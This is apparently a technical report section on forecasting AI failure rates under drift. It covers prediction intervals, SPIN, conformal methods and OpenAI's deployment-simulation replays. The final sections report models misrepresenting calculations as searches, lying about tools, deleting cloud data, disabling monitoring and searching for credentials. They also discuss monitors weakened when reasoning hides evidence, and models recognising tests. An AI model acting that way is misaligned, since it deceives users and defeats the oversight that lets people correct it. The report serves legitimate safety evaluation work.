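| Confidence interval for the historical mean | 12.4 to 19.6 | 18.9 | Seems to pass |
| Prediction interval that ignores time order | 5.1 to 26.9 | 24.7 | Fails two-sided, passes one-sided |
| Prediction interval from the line | 25.6 to 29.3 | 28.9 | Fails |

If the rate follows the line, the chance that the company measures 25 or less in month 11 is about 1%. To certify the underlying rate instead of the measured one, the company would need the line's confidence interval, whose formula omits the 1 under the square root. That interval is 26.1 to 28.8, all above 25, so the certificate fails for both rates.

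### How the width grows with the horizon

The 1 under the square root accounts for noise in the new measurement, $1/n$ for uncertainty about the height of the line, and the last term for uncertainty about its slope. The last term grows with the square of the distance from the middle of the data, because an error in the slope moves the line more at points farther from the middle.

| Month | Months ahead | Forecast | Line's 95% prediction interval |
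|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 23.9 | ± 1.6 |
| 11 | 3 | 27.5 | ± 1.9 |
| 14 | 6 | 32.7 | ± 2.3 |
| 20 | 12 | 43.3 | ± 3.3 |

The interval that ignores time order is ± 10.9 for every month, however distant, because nothing in its formula depends on the horizon.

Even the line's interval widens slowly. It puts the harmful rate at month 20 between 40.0 and 46.6, a very narrow range for a forecast made a year ahead from eight points. The interval assumes that the trend is a straight line and covers only the uncertainty about which line it is. That assumption gets harder to believe as the horizon grows.

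### What the formula leaves out

The straight line may be the wrong curve. Adding a squared term barely changes the fit, but the interval for month 11 becomes twice as wide, running from 25.9 to 33.4. A company that reports only the line's interval leaves out the uncertainty about which curve to use.

The spread of forecasts from several methods measures how much the methods disagree, and it can be too narrow to use as the interval because methods that share a mistake can agree closely. In the example, the spread runs from 16.0, the historical average, to 27.5, the forecast from the line. In *Think Before You Forecast*, Liang, Hong and colleagues (2026) generated many candidate forecasts from one fixed forecasting model and found that their diversity alone did not give calibrated uncertainty. They had to rescale the intervals using actual past errors, and even then they do not claim guaranteed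 coverage when the data shift.

Errors in successive months may also be correlated. The formula assumes that whatever pushed the rate above the line in one month is gone by the next. A model in which these effects are permanent also fits the eight months. In it, each month's rate is the previous month's rate plus an average rise of 1.86 and some noise. Its interval for month 11 is 25.1 to 32.1, so the certificate still fails, but only narrowly. By month 20 the interval is ± 9.6, about three times as wide as the line's.

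*Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift* (Huang, Ma and Michailidis, 2026) derives bounds on a forecaster's expected loss that hold for finite samples when observations depend on each other and conditions change. The bounds include an extra term for the mismatch between old and new conditions, and this term has to come from data that the forecaster sees before each forecast.

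Sudden breaks are the worst omission, because residuals from a calm period don't reflect them. If the company's patch works and the rate stays at 23, the result falls below the whole interval. A new jailbreak could push the rate far above the interval. If the company puts the chance of a break that large at one in ten, the interval's real coverage is about $0.9 \times 95\% = 85.5\%$. The company can't calculate that chance from the eight rates, so it has to estimate it from what it knows about its patches and attackers, and state the estimate in the certificate.

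### Comparing a new version with a trusted one

So far the company has had one system and a fixed limit. Often it has to decide whether to replace a version it trusts with a new one, and then both futures are uncertain, because the trusted version's performance drifts as well. SPIN, short for Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary settings, is the procedure that Chandak and colleagues built for this decision. It is meant to keep the chance of deploying a policy that turns out worse than the trusted one below a chosen level $\alpha$:

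1. Split the logs into two parts, one for finding a candidate policy and one for testing it.
2. In the first part, search for the policy with the highest lower bound on future performance. A policy with a slightly better forecast but much more uncertainty would be unlikely to pass the test.
3. In the second part, forecast the performance of both the candidate and the trusted policy as Prognosticator does, by extending a curve fitted to importance-weighted estimates.
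4. Compute a lower bound for the candidate and an upper bound for the trusted policy, each with a chance of error of $\alpha/2$, so that the chance of either being wrong is at most $\alpha$.
5. Deploy the candidate only if its lower bound is above the trusted policy's upper bound. Otherwise keep the trusted policy, collect more data and start again.

Using the formula for the line to get the bounds in step 4 would mean assuming normally distributed errors with the same spread at every date. Importance-weighted estimates violate both assumptions. Their spread depends on which policy was running when the data came in, and an occasional huge weight produces an extreme value.

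SPIN uses the wild bootstrap instead, which creates alternative histories from the observed one. It fits the curve, takes the residual at each date, flips the sign of each with probability one half, adds the results back to the curve and refits. In the monthly example, the month 8 rate of 23 is 0.83 above the line. If only that residual changes sign, the rate becomes 21.3 and the refitted line forecasts 26.3 for month 11 instead of 27.5. Across all 256 sign patterns of the eight residuals, the forecast ranges from 26.2 to 28.7. Because every residual stays at its own date, noisy periods remain noisy in the alternative histories.

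The procedure then puts these forecasts on a common scale. Let $a_i$ be the weight of past point $i$ in the forecast and $\hat\xi_i$ its residual. The estimated standard error of the forecast $\hat\rho$ is

$$\hat s = \sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2\,\hat\xi_i^2}$$

For each invented history, SPIN calculates how far the new forecast $\hat\rho^*$ is from the original one, in units of that history's own standard error: $t^* = (\hat\rho^* - \hat\rho)/\hat s^*$. The percentiles of $t^*$ replace the multiplier from Student's distribution, which gives the interval

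$$\big[\hat\rho - \hat s\, t^*_{1-\alpha/2},\;\; \hat\rho - \hat s\, t^*_{\alpha/2}\big]$$

In the terms used here, this is a confidence interval, although the algorithm's listing labels it a prediction interval. It bounds the expected performance in a future episode, without allowing for that episode's own noise. Chandak and colleagues prove that its coverage approaches $1-\alpha$ as the number of past episodes grows, but this gives no guarantee for a few dozen episodes. The proof assumes that performance follows the chosen kind of curve, that the episodes are independent and that every action had some chance of appearing in the logs.

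Lower is better for a harmful rate, so the inequality in step 5 reverses. The new version's upper bound must be below the trusted version's lower bound, which is 26.1 for the line in month 11. A new version with an upper bound of 25.8 would pass, although the company could not certify it against a limit of 25. Passing SPIN's test shows only that a replacement is no worse than the current system, which may be getting worse.

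Requiring two separate bounds not to overlap is also stricter than necessary. If the two forecasts have equal, independent and roughly normal errors, with $\alpha$ at 5%, they must differ by about 3.9 standard errors to pass. With a single bound on the difference, they must differ by about 2.3. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) puts a single lower bound on the improvement over the baseline, lets the new policy abstain from some decisions, and uses the baseline for those. In more than 2,000 repetitions on synthetic data, its method returned a policy worse than the baseline at most 5% of the time. To do this under drift, the company would have to forecast the difference between the two versions and bound that forecast.

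### Why slow drift was the most dangerous

Chandak and colleagues tested SPIN on a simulated recommender system in which the user's interests changed in a seasonal cycle. The trusted policy was close to the best possible at the start. They compared SPIN with a similar safety test that assumed no drift, and with a version that forecast the drift but had no safety test. The figures show how often each method broke the guarantee, against a target of 5%.

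| Drift | No safety test | Safety test that assumes no drift | SPIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Slow | 37.6% | 19.8% | 4.7% |
| Medium | 40.2% | 15.3% | 6.4% |
| Fast | 38.6% | 11.9% | 6.6% |

The test that assumed no drift did worst when drift was slow. Fast drift makes past performance fluctuate, which widens the intervals. The candidate then rarely passes, and the system usually keeps the trusted policy, which is safe by definition. Slow drift leaves the intervals narrow but centred on past performance, so the test approves policies that suited last season with no sign of a problem.

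These results are a good reason for an issuer to check whether a method that ignores drift is harmless, even when drift is small. "Slow" refers only to the lowest speed above zero in one simulation, so the table does not show what rate of change would be dangerous for a chat assistant.

SPIN slightly exceeded its target at the two higher speeds. Its guarantee holds only in the limit, and it reuses test data from earlier rounds, so successive tests are not independent. Chandak and colleagues accepted this to get narrower intervals, and they consider the resulting error negligible compared with the error from assuming no drift. Other ways of splitting the data gave violation rates between 3.6% and 7.0% under drift.

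Without drift, SPIN's caution limited its improvement on the trusted policy to 0.62, compared with 0.85 for the simpler test. With slow drift, SPIN improved on the trusted policy by 0.28 and the simpler test by only 0.12, because the simpler test kept deploying policies whose losses offset the gains from others. These figures are averages over 1,000 combinations of settings, which are more informative for a user than the best result.

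On a simulator of type 1 diabetes, where the task was to improve a doctor's insulin prescription, performance did not follow the assumed curve exactly. SPIN's failure rate still stayed near 5%, while the simpler test again failed much more often under drift. This is encouraging, but both environments changed smoothly, without sudden breaks.

### Conformal prediction and drift

The line's interval and SPIN's both depend on a fitted curve. Conformal prediction makes no assumption about the curve and takes the width from the forecaster's own past errors. In the simplest version, split conformal prediction, the user makes forecasts for $n$ past cases that played no part in fitting the model and lists the absolute errors. The interval is the new forecast plus or minus the error at position

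$$\lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$$

in the list, counting from the smallest. If the new error is equally likely to rank anywhere among all $n+1$, it falls within the interval with probability at least $1-\alpha$, whatever the model and whatever the shape of the noise.

The company has three suitable errors from its backtest of the line: 0.3, 0.3 and 1.1. The half-width of a 95% interval would be the fourth smallest error, but there are only three, so the interval is infinite. A finite 95% interval requires at least 19 past errors, which for forecasts three months ahead means two years of monthly data. Three errors are enough for a 75% interval, 27.5 ± 1.1, if the assumption behind the method holds.

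That assumption is exchangeability, which means every ordering of the errors is equally likely. Drift violates this assumption. In the extreme case where errors grow a little every month, each new error is larger than all the earlier ones, so a finite 95% interval misses every time.

Changing the system can do the same damage even when the users and questions stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) had eight small language models answer multiple-choice questions and used conformal prediction to produce sets of answers that should contain the right one 90% of the time. They varied only the temperature, which controls how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible answers, and the quantization, which stores the model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. On average, the sets contained the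 right answer 90.2% of the time when the settings matched those used for calibration and 63.9% of the time when they differed, with a worst case of 50.8%.

Operators routinely change both settings, to save memory or because a default has changed, so a certificate built on conformal intervals should name both settings. Alternatively, the issuer can calibrate separately for every combination the operator might use and keep the widest threshold. Doula and Mühlhäuser prove that this preserves coverage for each combination, but it makes the answer sets larger and does not protect against a setting that nobody tested.

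An issuer also cannot judge how much coverage will be lost from the size of the shift. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) followed eight supply-chain classification tasks through the first months of COVID-19. Coverage fell by less than 1% on some and by more than 70% on others. Standard drift detectors flagged all eight, but their readings had almost no correlation with the loss of coverage.

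Drift can also make intervals too wide. In *Green SARC* (2026), which sets cost limits for AI agents, a conformal bound calibrated on short conversations covered 98.8% of long ones against a target of 90%. The extra coverage was safe but would have blocked work that was within budget.

### Giving recent errors more weight

If old errors are unrepresentative, the obvious repair is to count them less. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, give each past observation a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 and take a weighted percentile of the errors. They also prove how much coverage drift can cost. For independent observations $Z_1, \dots, Z_n$ and a new one $Z_{n+1}$,

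$$\text{loss of coverage} \;\le\; 2\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{w_i}{1+\sum_j w_j}\; d_{\mathrm{TV}}(Z_i, Z_{n+1})$$

The total variation distance $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If nothing drifts, every distance is zero and the weights do not reduce coverage.

Suppose the company forecasts daily rates, has 200 past errors, and the distribution moves by 0.001 a day. With equal weights, coverage could fall by as much as 20 percentage points under the bound, from 95% to 75%. If each day counts 3% less than the day after it, the loss is at most about 6 points. On records of Australian electricity use, the coverage of ordinary conformal intervals fell far below the 90% target for a long stretch, while the coverage of weighted intervals stayed close to it.

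Faster decay reduces the possible loss further but soon makes the interval useless. The weighted percentile treats the unknown new error as infinitely large. If each error has less than 95% of the weight of the next, that infinite value always has more than 5% of the total weight, so a 95% interval is infinite no matter how long the record is. Slower decay can still leave a small effective sample, and *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) warns that coverage then varies widely from one calibration set to another.

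The user has to fix the weights in advance, so choosing them well takes some prior knowledge of how fast conditions change. Like rolling windows, weighting cannot remove the drift between the newest data and the month in question.

### Widening the interval after each miss

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed a method that needs no such knowledge. It changes the interval's nominal miss rate $\alpha_t$ after every result:

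$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

Here $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the interval missed and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is the step size. A miss lowers $\alpha_t$, which widens the next interval, and a hit narrows it slightly. With a 5% target, 19 hits offset one miss.

Gibbs and Candès tested the adaptive method on daily stock volatility with a 90% coverage target and a step size of 0.005. The fixed method failed to cover the volatility of Fannie Mae, a US mortgage company, during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive method's coverage, averaged over two-year windows, stayed within the range that chance alone would produce. They tested twelve stocks and plotted the four on which the fixed method clearly failed, but the adaptive method did well on all twelve. In *Green SARC*, the adaptive method also brought excessive coverage down from 98.8% to 90.0%.

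The guarantee requires no assumptions about the data at all. After $T$ intervals, the share of misses differs from the target by at most

$$\left|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max\{\alpha_1, 1-\alpha_1\}+\gamma}{T\gamma}$$

For a year of monthly intervals, a 5% target and the step size above, the right side is 15.9. The left side can never exceed 0.95, so the guarantee rules out nothing. Guaranteeing a difference of at most 5 percentage points would take 3,820 months, more than 300 years. A step size of 0.5 lowers the one-year bound to 24 percentage points, but a single miss then makes the interval infinite for the next 17 months.

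Forecasts that reach further ahead take longer to check. If the company makes a three-month-ahead forecast every month, it issues two more intervals before it learns that one has missed.

### Long-run coverage and next month's coverage

Even a guarantee of this kind over a short period would apply to the average over many intervals, whereas the certificate concerns one month. A forecaster who predicts "between 0% and 100%" for 19 months and gives an impossible range in the twentieth has 95% coverage, but none of these intervals is informative. Liang, Ren and Chen (2026) also object, in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, that the right long-run frequency ensures neither reliable coverage at any particular time nor informative intervals. All the company's misses could fall in the months when someone publishes a new jailbreak, which are the months the certificate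 is meant for.

Controlling the long-run miss rate too tightly can make individual intervals worse. In *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) consider data that do not drift. Over 1,000 independent forecasts, perfect 95% intervals should miss 50 times on average, but the count will typically be off by about 7 by chance. A method that has to keep the count closer to 50 must deliberately make its intervals too wide after more misses than expected and too narrow after fewer.

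They consider methods whose long-run miss rate may differ from the target by an amount that shrinks like $T^{-\beta}$. They show that for $\beta$ up to one half, such a method can match ordinary conformal prediction on stable data, up to a constant factor. Above one half, its accumulated coverage error must grow faster, in proportion to $T^\beta$. The adaptive method with a fixed step size has $\beta = 1$, the tightest control, so its coverage keeps fluctuating even on stable data.

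According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), long-run coverage is generally the best one can hope for when the data may be arbitrary. Coming closer to a claim about a particular date requires assumptions. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) bounds coverage over shorter periods without knowing the size of the shift, but its bound requires coverage to change smoothly as the interval widens. Liang, Ren and Chen assume independent observations, and their method discards old calibration data when it detects a change.

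Recovering faster after a shift also helps. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) tests a method that also revises its earlier predictions. After a sudden simulated shift, the method's coverage stayed near 90%, with intervals about a quarter narrower than those of the best alternative. All of these methods react to observed outcomes, so an interval for month 11 that the company issued in month 8 cannot account for a break in month 10.

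### Intervals for accuracy without labels

Every interval so far requires past scores, which an issuer without labels does not have. Elder, Arnold and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Prediction Intervals for Model Performance*, tried to put an interval on a classifier's accuracy using only unlabelled inputs. One model estimates the classifier's accuracy on a new batch, and a second, which they call an uncertainty model, predicts how far off that estimate will be.

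The second model needs examples of wrong estimates to learn from. Elder and colleagues made these by resampling 15 public datasets so that the test data and the new data ranged from having the same mix of inputs to having no overlap. They trained the uncertainty model on 14 datasets and tested it on the fifteenth, repeating this for each dataset. Its most useful features came from models trained to tell the old inputs from the new ones, which measure how much the inputs have changed.

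They scored each interval by a penalty that rises when it is too narrow and, less steeply in most settings, when it is too wide. For one of the accuracy estimators, the average penalty was 2.41 with ordinary standard-error intervals, 1.77 when those intervals were rescaled to fit the simulated drift, and 1.33 with the uncertainty model. On a second, more realistic kind of drift, the figures were 1.75, 1.15 and 0.97, so rescaling alone achieved about three quarters of the uncertainty model's improvement. Rescaling is worth trying first for anyone who can simulate plausible drift. The penalty doesn't measure how often a nominal 95% interval contains the true accuracy, so an issuer would have to check coverage separately.

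*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) presents MOVAL, a tool that adjusts a model's confidence separately for each class. This lets it estimate measures such as AUROC, as well as accuracy, from unlabelled data. It also works better when some classes are rare, as harmful answers are.

The main weakness is the assumption that all drift is covariate shift. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes this assumption as common in the field, and Elder and colleagues simulated only that kind of drift. If the company revised its content policy in month 10, the conversations would look the same as before, so a method that uses only conversations would show no change in the rate of disallowed answers. These methods also need the new inputs, so they could help the company estimate its rate in month 11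 only once that month's conversations had arrived, but it has to decide on the certificate in month 8.

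## Forecasting a new model's failure rates before release

A company that is about to replace the model behind its assistant cannot fit a trend, because the new model has no past failure rates. The company does have recent conversations with the old model, and it can have the new model answer those. OpenAI calls this deployment simulation. Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. Sample recent conversations. The developer picks user messages at random from the old model's traffic, keeps each conversation up to that message and deletes the rest.
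2. Regenerate the next answer. The new model replies to each message in a setting as close as possible to the real service.
3. Audit for new failures. An automated search goes through the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the developer's list.
4. Freeze the graders and the rates. The developer adds any new failures to the list, fixes the grading instructions for each category, and records the share of replies that fail as its forecast.
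5. Compare after release. The same graders score real traffic, which shows whether the developer missed a category, got a direction wrong or misjudged a rate.

In their notation, $X \to Y$ is a replay in which model $X$ answers conversations from the period when model $Y$ was in service. The failure rate for category $c$ in the replay, $r_c(X \to Y)$, is the forecast of $r_c(X)$, the failure rate for that category once $X$ is in service.

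Each replay tests a single answer from the new model. The earlier answers in the conversation came from the old model, and the user never reacts to the new one, so replays could miss a failure that builds up over several of the new model's replies. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

The audit is needed because a fixed list of failures cannot include one that the new model introduces. Williams and colleagues know of one significant new kind of misalignment in the ChatGPT traffic they studied. In this behavior, called calculator hacking, GPT-5.1 did calculations in the browser and presented them as searches. They ran the audit retrospectively and found that it would have caught this before release.

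They also calculated how common a new failure has to be for an audit to find it reliably. They assumed that there are at most ten new types of failure and that the audit never misses one that appears at least ten times. To keep the chance of missing any type below 5%, each type must be expected to appear about 20 times. In the 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations they audited after release, that is a rate of 2.9 per 100,000. By the same rule, a replay of 200,000 conversations would reliably find only new failures that occur at least 10 times per 100,000. The only evidence that the audit is as sensitive as they assumed comes from calculator hacking, which was a fairly common failure.

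### The GPT-5.4 forecasts

The main test used 20 categories of misbehaviour and real traffic from the second and third weeks after GPT-5.4's release. Williams and colleagues compared the replay with two forecasts that take less work. One was the previous-rate baseline, which here was GPT-5.2's rate in service. The other used Challenging Prompts, a test from OpenAI's system cards (the safety reports it publishes with its models). Challenging Prompts consists of real prompts on which earlier models misbehaved, and it covers nine of the 20 categories, all disallowed content.

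To estimate failure rates in ordinary use from scores on deliberately difficult prompts, the researchers fitted a line for each category, relating the logarithm of the test score to the logarithm of the real rate for three earlier models. A forecast from a line fitted to only three points can easily be wrong. GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe answers to the prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, so the line predicted 0.7 failures per 100,000 replies. The actual rate was 11.4, and the replay had predicted 12.0.

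When deciding on a release, the direction of a change may matter more than its size. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the replay predicted the direction correctly 12 times (92%) and Challenging Prompts 7 times (54%). These cases pool the launches of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, although the forum summary by Williams and colleagues presents the results as GPT-5.4's. Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts were on extremism, where every model had passed every prompt, so the test predicted no change. Across all 20 categories, the replay was right for 84% of changes of at least 1.5×. On the nine disallowed-content categories with small changes included, it was right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

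OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecast rates were off by a median factor of 1.5 across the three launches. The correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is less impressive than it sounds, because some categories are more than a hundred times as common as others, and any forecast that puts the common ones high and the rare ones low will correlate well.

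The previous-rate baseline was much harder to beat. The researchers had registered in advance that they would score each forecast $p$ by

$$-\frac{1}{N}\big[K\log p + (N-K)\log(1-p)\big]$$

where $K$ is the number of failures among $N$ real replies, and lower is better. The replay scored better than the baseline in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse ($p = 0.66$). The study therefore gives no support to the hypothesis that replaying conversations forecasts better than assuming no change. OpenAI's announcement of the method leaves this result out and reports only the comparison on categories with large changes.

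These are some of the forecasts, in failures per 100,000 replies:

| Category | GPT-5.2 in service | Replay forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

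The average depends mostly on a few categories, because the scoring rule gives most weight to common failures. The replay does much better on lying about tools and much worse on fabricated facts, and these differences almost exactly cancel. Calculator hacking accounts for most of what remains. The result is too sensitive to these three categories to show that the two methods are equally good.

Williams and colleagues point out that the replay beat the baseline in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, where it was most needed, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. They suggest that many rates hardly changed between the two models, which favors the baseline, and that the replay's own bias matters most when the change is small.

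An issuer can't use that split, though, because nobody knows before release which rates will change. The issuer does know where the replay forecasts a change. In the GPT-5.4 figures, eight forecasts differed from the previous rate by a factor of 1.5 or more. The replay was closer to the true rate in four of them, and the previous rate was closer in the other four.

The timing also limits what the study can prove. The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. It then made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the measurement period of 12 to 26 March had ended but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The forecasts in the main analysis were therefore made without knowledge of the outcomes, but they relied on a pipeline update that the team made after release.

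Once they had seen the outcomes, the researchers found two mistakes. One was an error in the Challenging Prompts estimates. The other was a figure of 74 for GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts, which should have been 267.7 and had made the previous-rate baseline look much worse than it was. They published the $p$-values for all three stages:

| Stage | Replay against previous rate | Replay against Challenging Prompts |
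|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of 6 March | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Forecasts of 20 April | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The last figure is just under the usual 0.05 threshold, but Williams and colleagues do not treat it as confirmatory because they made the corrections after seeing the results.

A certificate with an upper limit fails only when the real rate is higher than the forecast. In 9 of the 20 categories, GPT-5.4's real rate was more than 1.5 times the forecast. If the chat assistant's new model had a forecast of 0.2%, errors like these would put it over the 0.3% limit nearly half the time. With the previous-rate baseline, the real rate was more than 1.5 times the forecast in 6 of the 20 categories.

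Split conformal prediction can turn the 20 past errors into a bound. A one-sided 95% bound uses the largest error, which is a factor of 21 for the replay and about 5 for the baseline. A forecast of 0.2% then gives a limit of about 4% with the replay and 1% with the baseline. This treats the assistant's category as exchangeable with OpenAI's, which is doubtful, and all 20 errors come from one launch. The bound is still a better guide than the median error to what an issuer could promise. The errors also describe the second and third weeks after release, while the company's certificate has to cover 20 weeks.

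### Changed conversations and imperfect replay

A forecast can miss because people start asking for different things, or because the replay does not reproduce the real service. After release, the developer can separate these by replaying the new model on its own traffic. For GPT-5.4, the total error is the product of two ratios:

$$\frac{r_c(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r_c(5.4)} = \underbrace{\frac{r_c(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r_c(5.4 \to 5.4)}}_{\text{changed conversations}} \times \underbrace{\frac{r_c(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r_c(5.4)}}_{\text{unfaithful replay}}$$

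The first ratio measures the effect of changing only the conversations, and the second measures the effect of changing only the environment. These errors can partly cancel. If old conversations make a failure 1.5 times as common and the replay environment makes it half as common, the forecast is 25% too low, which is smaller than either error alone.

Unfaithful replay caused most of the largest errors, including the 21-fold miss on calculator hacking. With a perfect replay, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5, caused by changes in the conversations. Williams and colleagues suspect that the replay was unfaithful mainly because its sampling pipeline differed from the one serving real users, a problem they have since fixed. This is encouraging for chat because engineers can repair a pipeline more easily than they can predict what users will do.

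The researchers sampled GPT-5.2's conversations from 11 December to 31 January because a long window may be less sensitive to seasonal changes. They now think the most recent traffic may have been a better choice, because failure rates can change as much while one model is in use as they do between models.

The full decomposition requires the new model's own traffic, which does not exist before release. But the developer can test the replay on the old model, whose real failure rates it knows. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) does this by replaying GPT-5.5 on GPT-5.5's conversations. The replay's estimates were off by a median factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour such as concealing uncertainty.

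Some of that error is chance. If two samples contain $k_1$ and $k_2$ failures and the true rates are equal, the measured rates will differ by less than the following factor about 90% of the time:

$$\exp\!\left(1.645\sqrt{\frac{1}{k_1}+\frac{1}{k_2}}\right)$$

The factor is 2.1 with 10 failures in each sample and 1.2 with 200. OpenAI found that the errors for disallowed content were mostly consistent with noise, but several of the errors for misaligned behaviour were too large to be explained by noise.

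OpenAI now compares the new model's replay with the old model's replay, since a bias common to both cancels in the ratio. An issuer who needs a rate could correct for replay error by multiplying the old model's real rate by that ratio. For harassment, the replays gave 37.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4. Multiplying GPT-5.2's real rate of 56.0 by the ratio gives a forecast of 54.4 for GPT-5.4, much closer to the actual 63.4 than the uncorrected 36.5. For sexual content, the same correction would have lowered the forecast from 92.1 to 81.4, further from the actual rate of 110.2. The correction helps only if the replay distorts both models' behaviour in the same way.

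For GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the GPT-5.6 models, this comparison predicted about as much disallowed content as for GPT-5.5. Two categories showed statistically significant changes: sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07%, and poor responses on mental health fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI tested each category at the 10% level without correcting for the number of tests, so with ten categories it should expect about one false positive when nothing has changed.

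Later forecasts have so far added little evidence about accuracy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) published forecasts at release, but by the next model the pipeline had changed so much that OpenAI could not fairly check them. The GPT-5.5 card predicted that 56 in 100,000 replies would violate the harassment policy. The GPT-5.6 card predicted 8.6 in 100,000 for GPT-5.6, yet found no significant change in harassment between the two models, so most of the gap probably comes from the change in measurement. Checking a forecast later requires running the old pipeline alongside the new one.

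These forecasts also describe the model alone. OpenAI expects users to see fewer violations than the GPT-5.5 card predicts, because filters and other safeguards stop some of them. A certificate has to state whether its metric counts replies before or after those safeguards are applied.

### Replaying the work of coding agents

A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, reading files, running programs and sending requests over a network. To replay the task exactly, the developer would have to restore everything the tools touched. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems instead could cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

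OpenAI's solution is to have a second language model invent the tools' responses. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex. They gave the simulator four aids:

- the original conversation, so that it can return the same result when the new model makes the same call
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it can run commands
- a database of past tool calls and their responses
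- read-only access to network services

To measure the simulator's realism, researchers showed a GPT-5.4 judge one real and one simulated ending to each task and asked it to pick the real one. The judge picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all four aids, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Failure rates can differ even when a judge cannot tell simulated behavior from real behavior. OpenAI's announcement gives more direct evidence that they match. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding tasks, its misalignment rates were just about within the error bars of the real ones. In OpenAI's two latest reports, which used GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, the simulated version's win rate was about 42%. This could be because the simulation was less realistic or because the judge was more perceptive.

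The forecasts for agents have had one partial success. The replay predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously misaligned actions, such as deleting cloud data without asking or disabling a monitoring system, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI then monitored how employees actually used the model and saw increases of similar size.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) forecast that Astra would show serious misalignment less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. On 54,218 replayed tasks, a monitor flagged 34 of Astra's endings for serious misalignment (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%). The ratio is 2.1, while chance alone would usually produce a ratio below 1.4 with counts of this size. However, Astra searched for credentials more often than Sol.

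Part of the drop could come from the monitor. It relies on the model's written reasoning, which is less likely to contain incriminating information in Astra than in earlier models, according to the same system card. If the monitor catches a smaller share of Astra's failures, flags will fall further than failures. Freezing the grader does not fix this, because the evidence it depends on still changes.

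Monitors also have trouble with failures that their instructions don't describe. For the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI removed one category at a time from its monitor's instructions and had the monitor grade real examples of serious misalignment from that category. The monitor still rated 95% of them at severity 2 or above, but fewer than half at severity 3. OpenAI's staff mainly review cases at severity 3 and 4, so they might never read the first examples of a new failure.

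All these tasks came from OpenAI employees. OpenAI treats the results as evidence about risk inside the company and warns that outside use will differ.

### Models that recognise a test

Forecasts from artificial tests are also less reliable because a model may behave better when it detects a test. Replaying real conversations removes most of the clues that the model is being tested. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify complete conversations as tests or real use. It classified 5.4% of real conversations as tests, compared with 5.1% of replayed conversations and 98.9% to 100% of conversations from each traditional evaluation.

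The judge relied mostly on format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called `solution.py`. Its mistakes on real traffic often involved people trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested during the task, so the researchers also searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment. They found these in 0.018% of real conversations and in 1.2% to 26.8% of conversations in traditional alignment tests. Reasoning about graders or oversight more broadly appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and 62% to 76% of conversations in those tests. On all three measures, the rate in the replay was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real conversations.

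Later models may be more likely to recognize a test. In the Codex replay, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%. The rate in the original traffic was 0.76%, but that traffic came from a mixture of models, so OpenAI considers the realism test more informative about evaluation awareness than these rates. In that test, the judge picked the simulated ending 42.6% of the time. OpenAI also repeated the comparison on tasks where neither model had mentioned a test, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This rules out an effect of awareness that Astra stated in its reasoning, but unstated awareness could still have had an effect.

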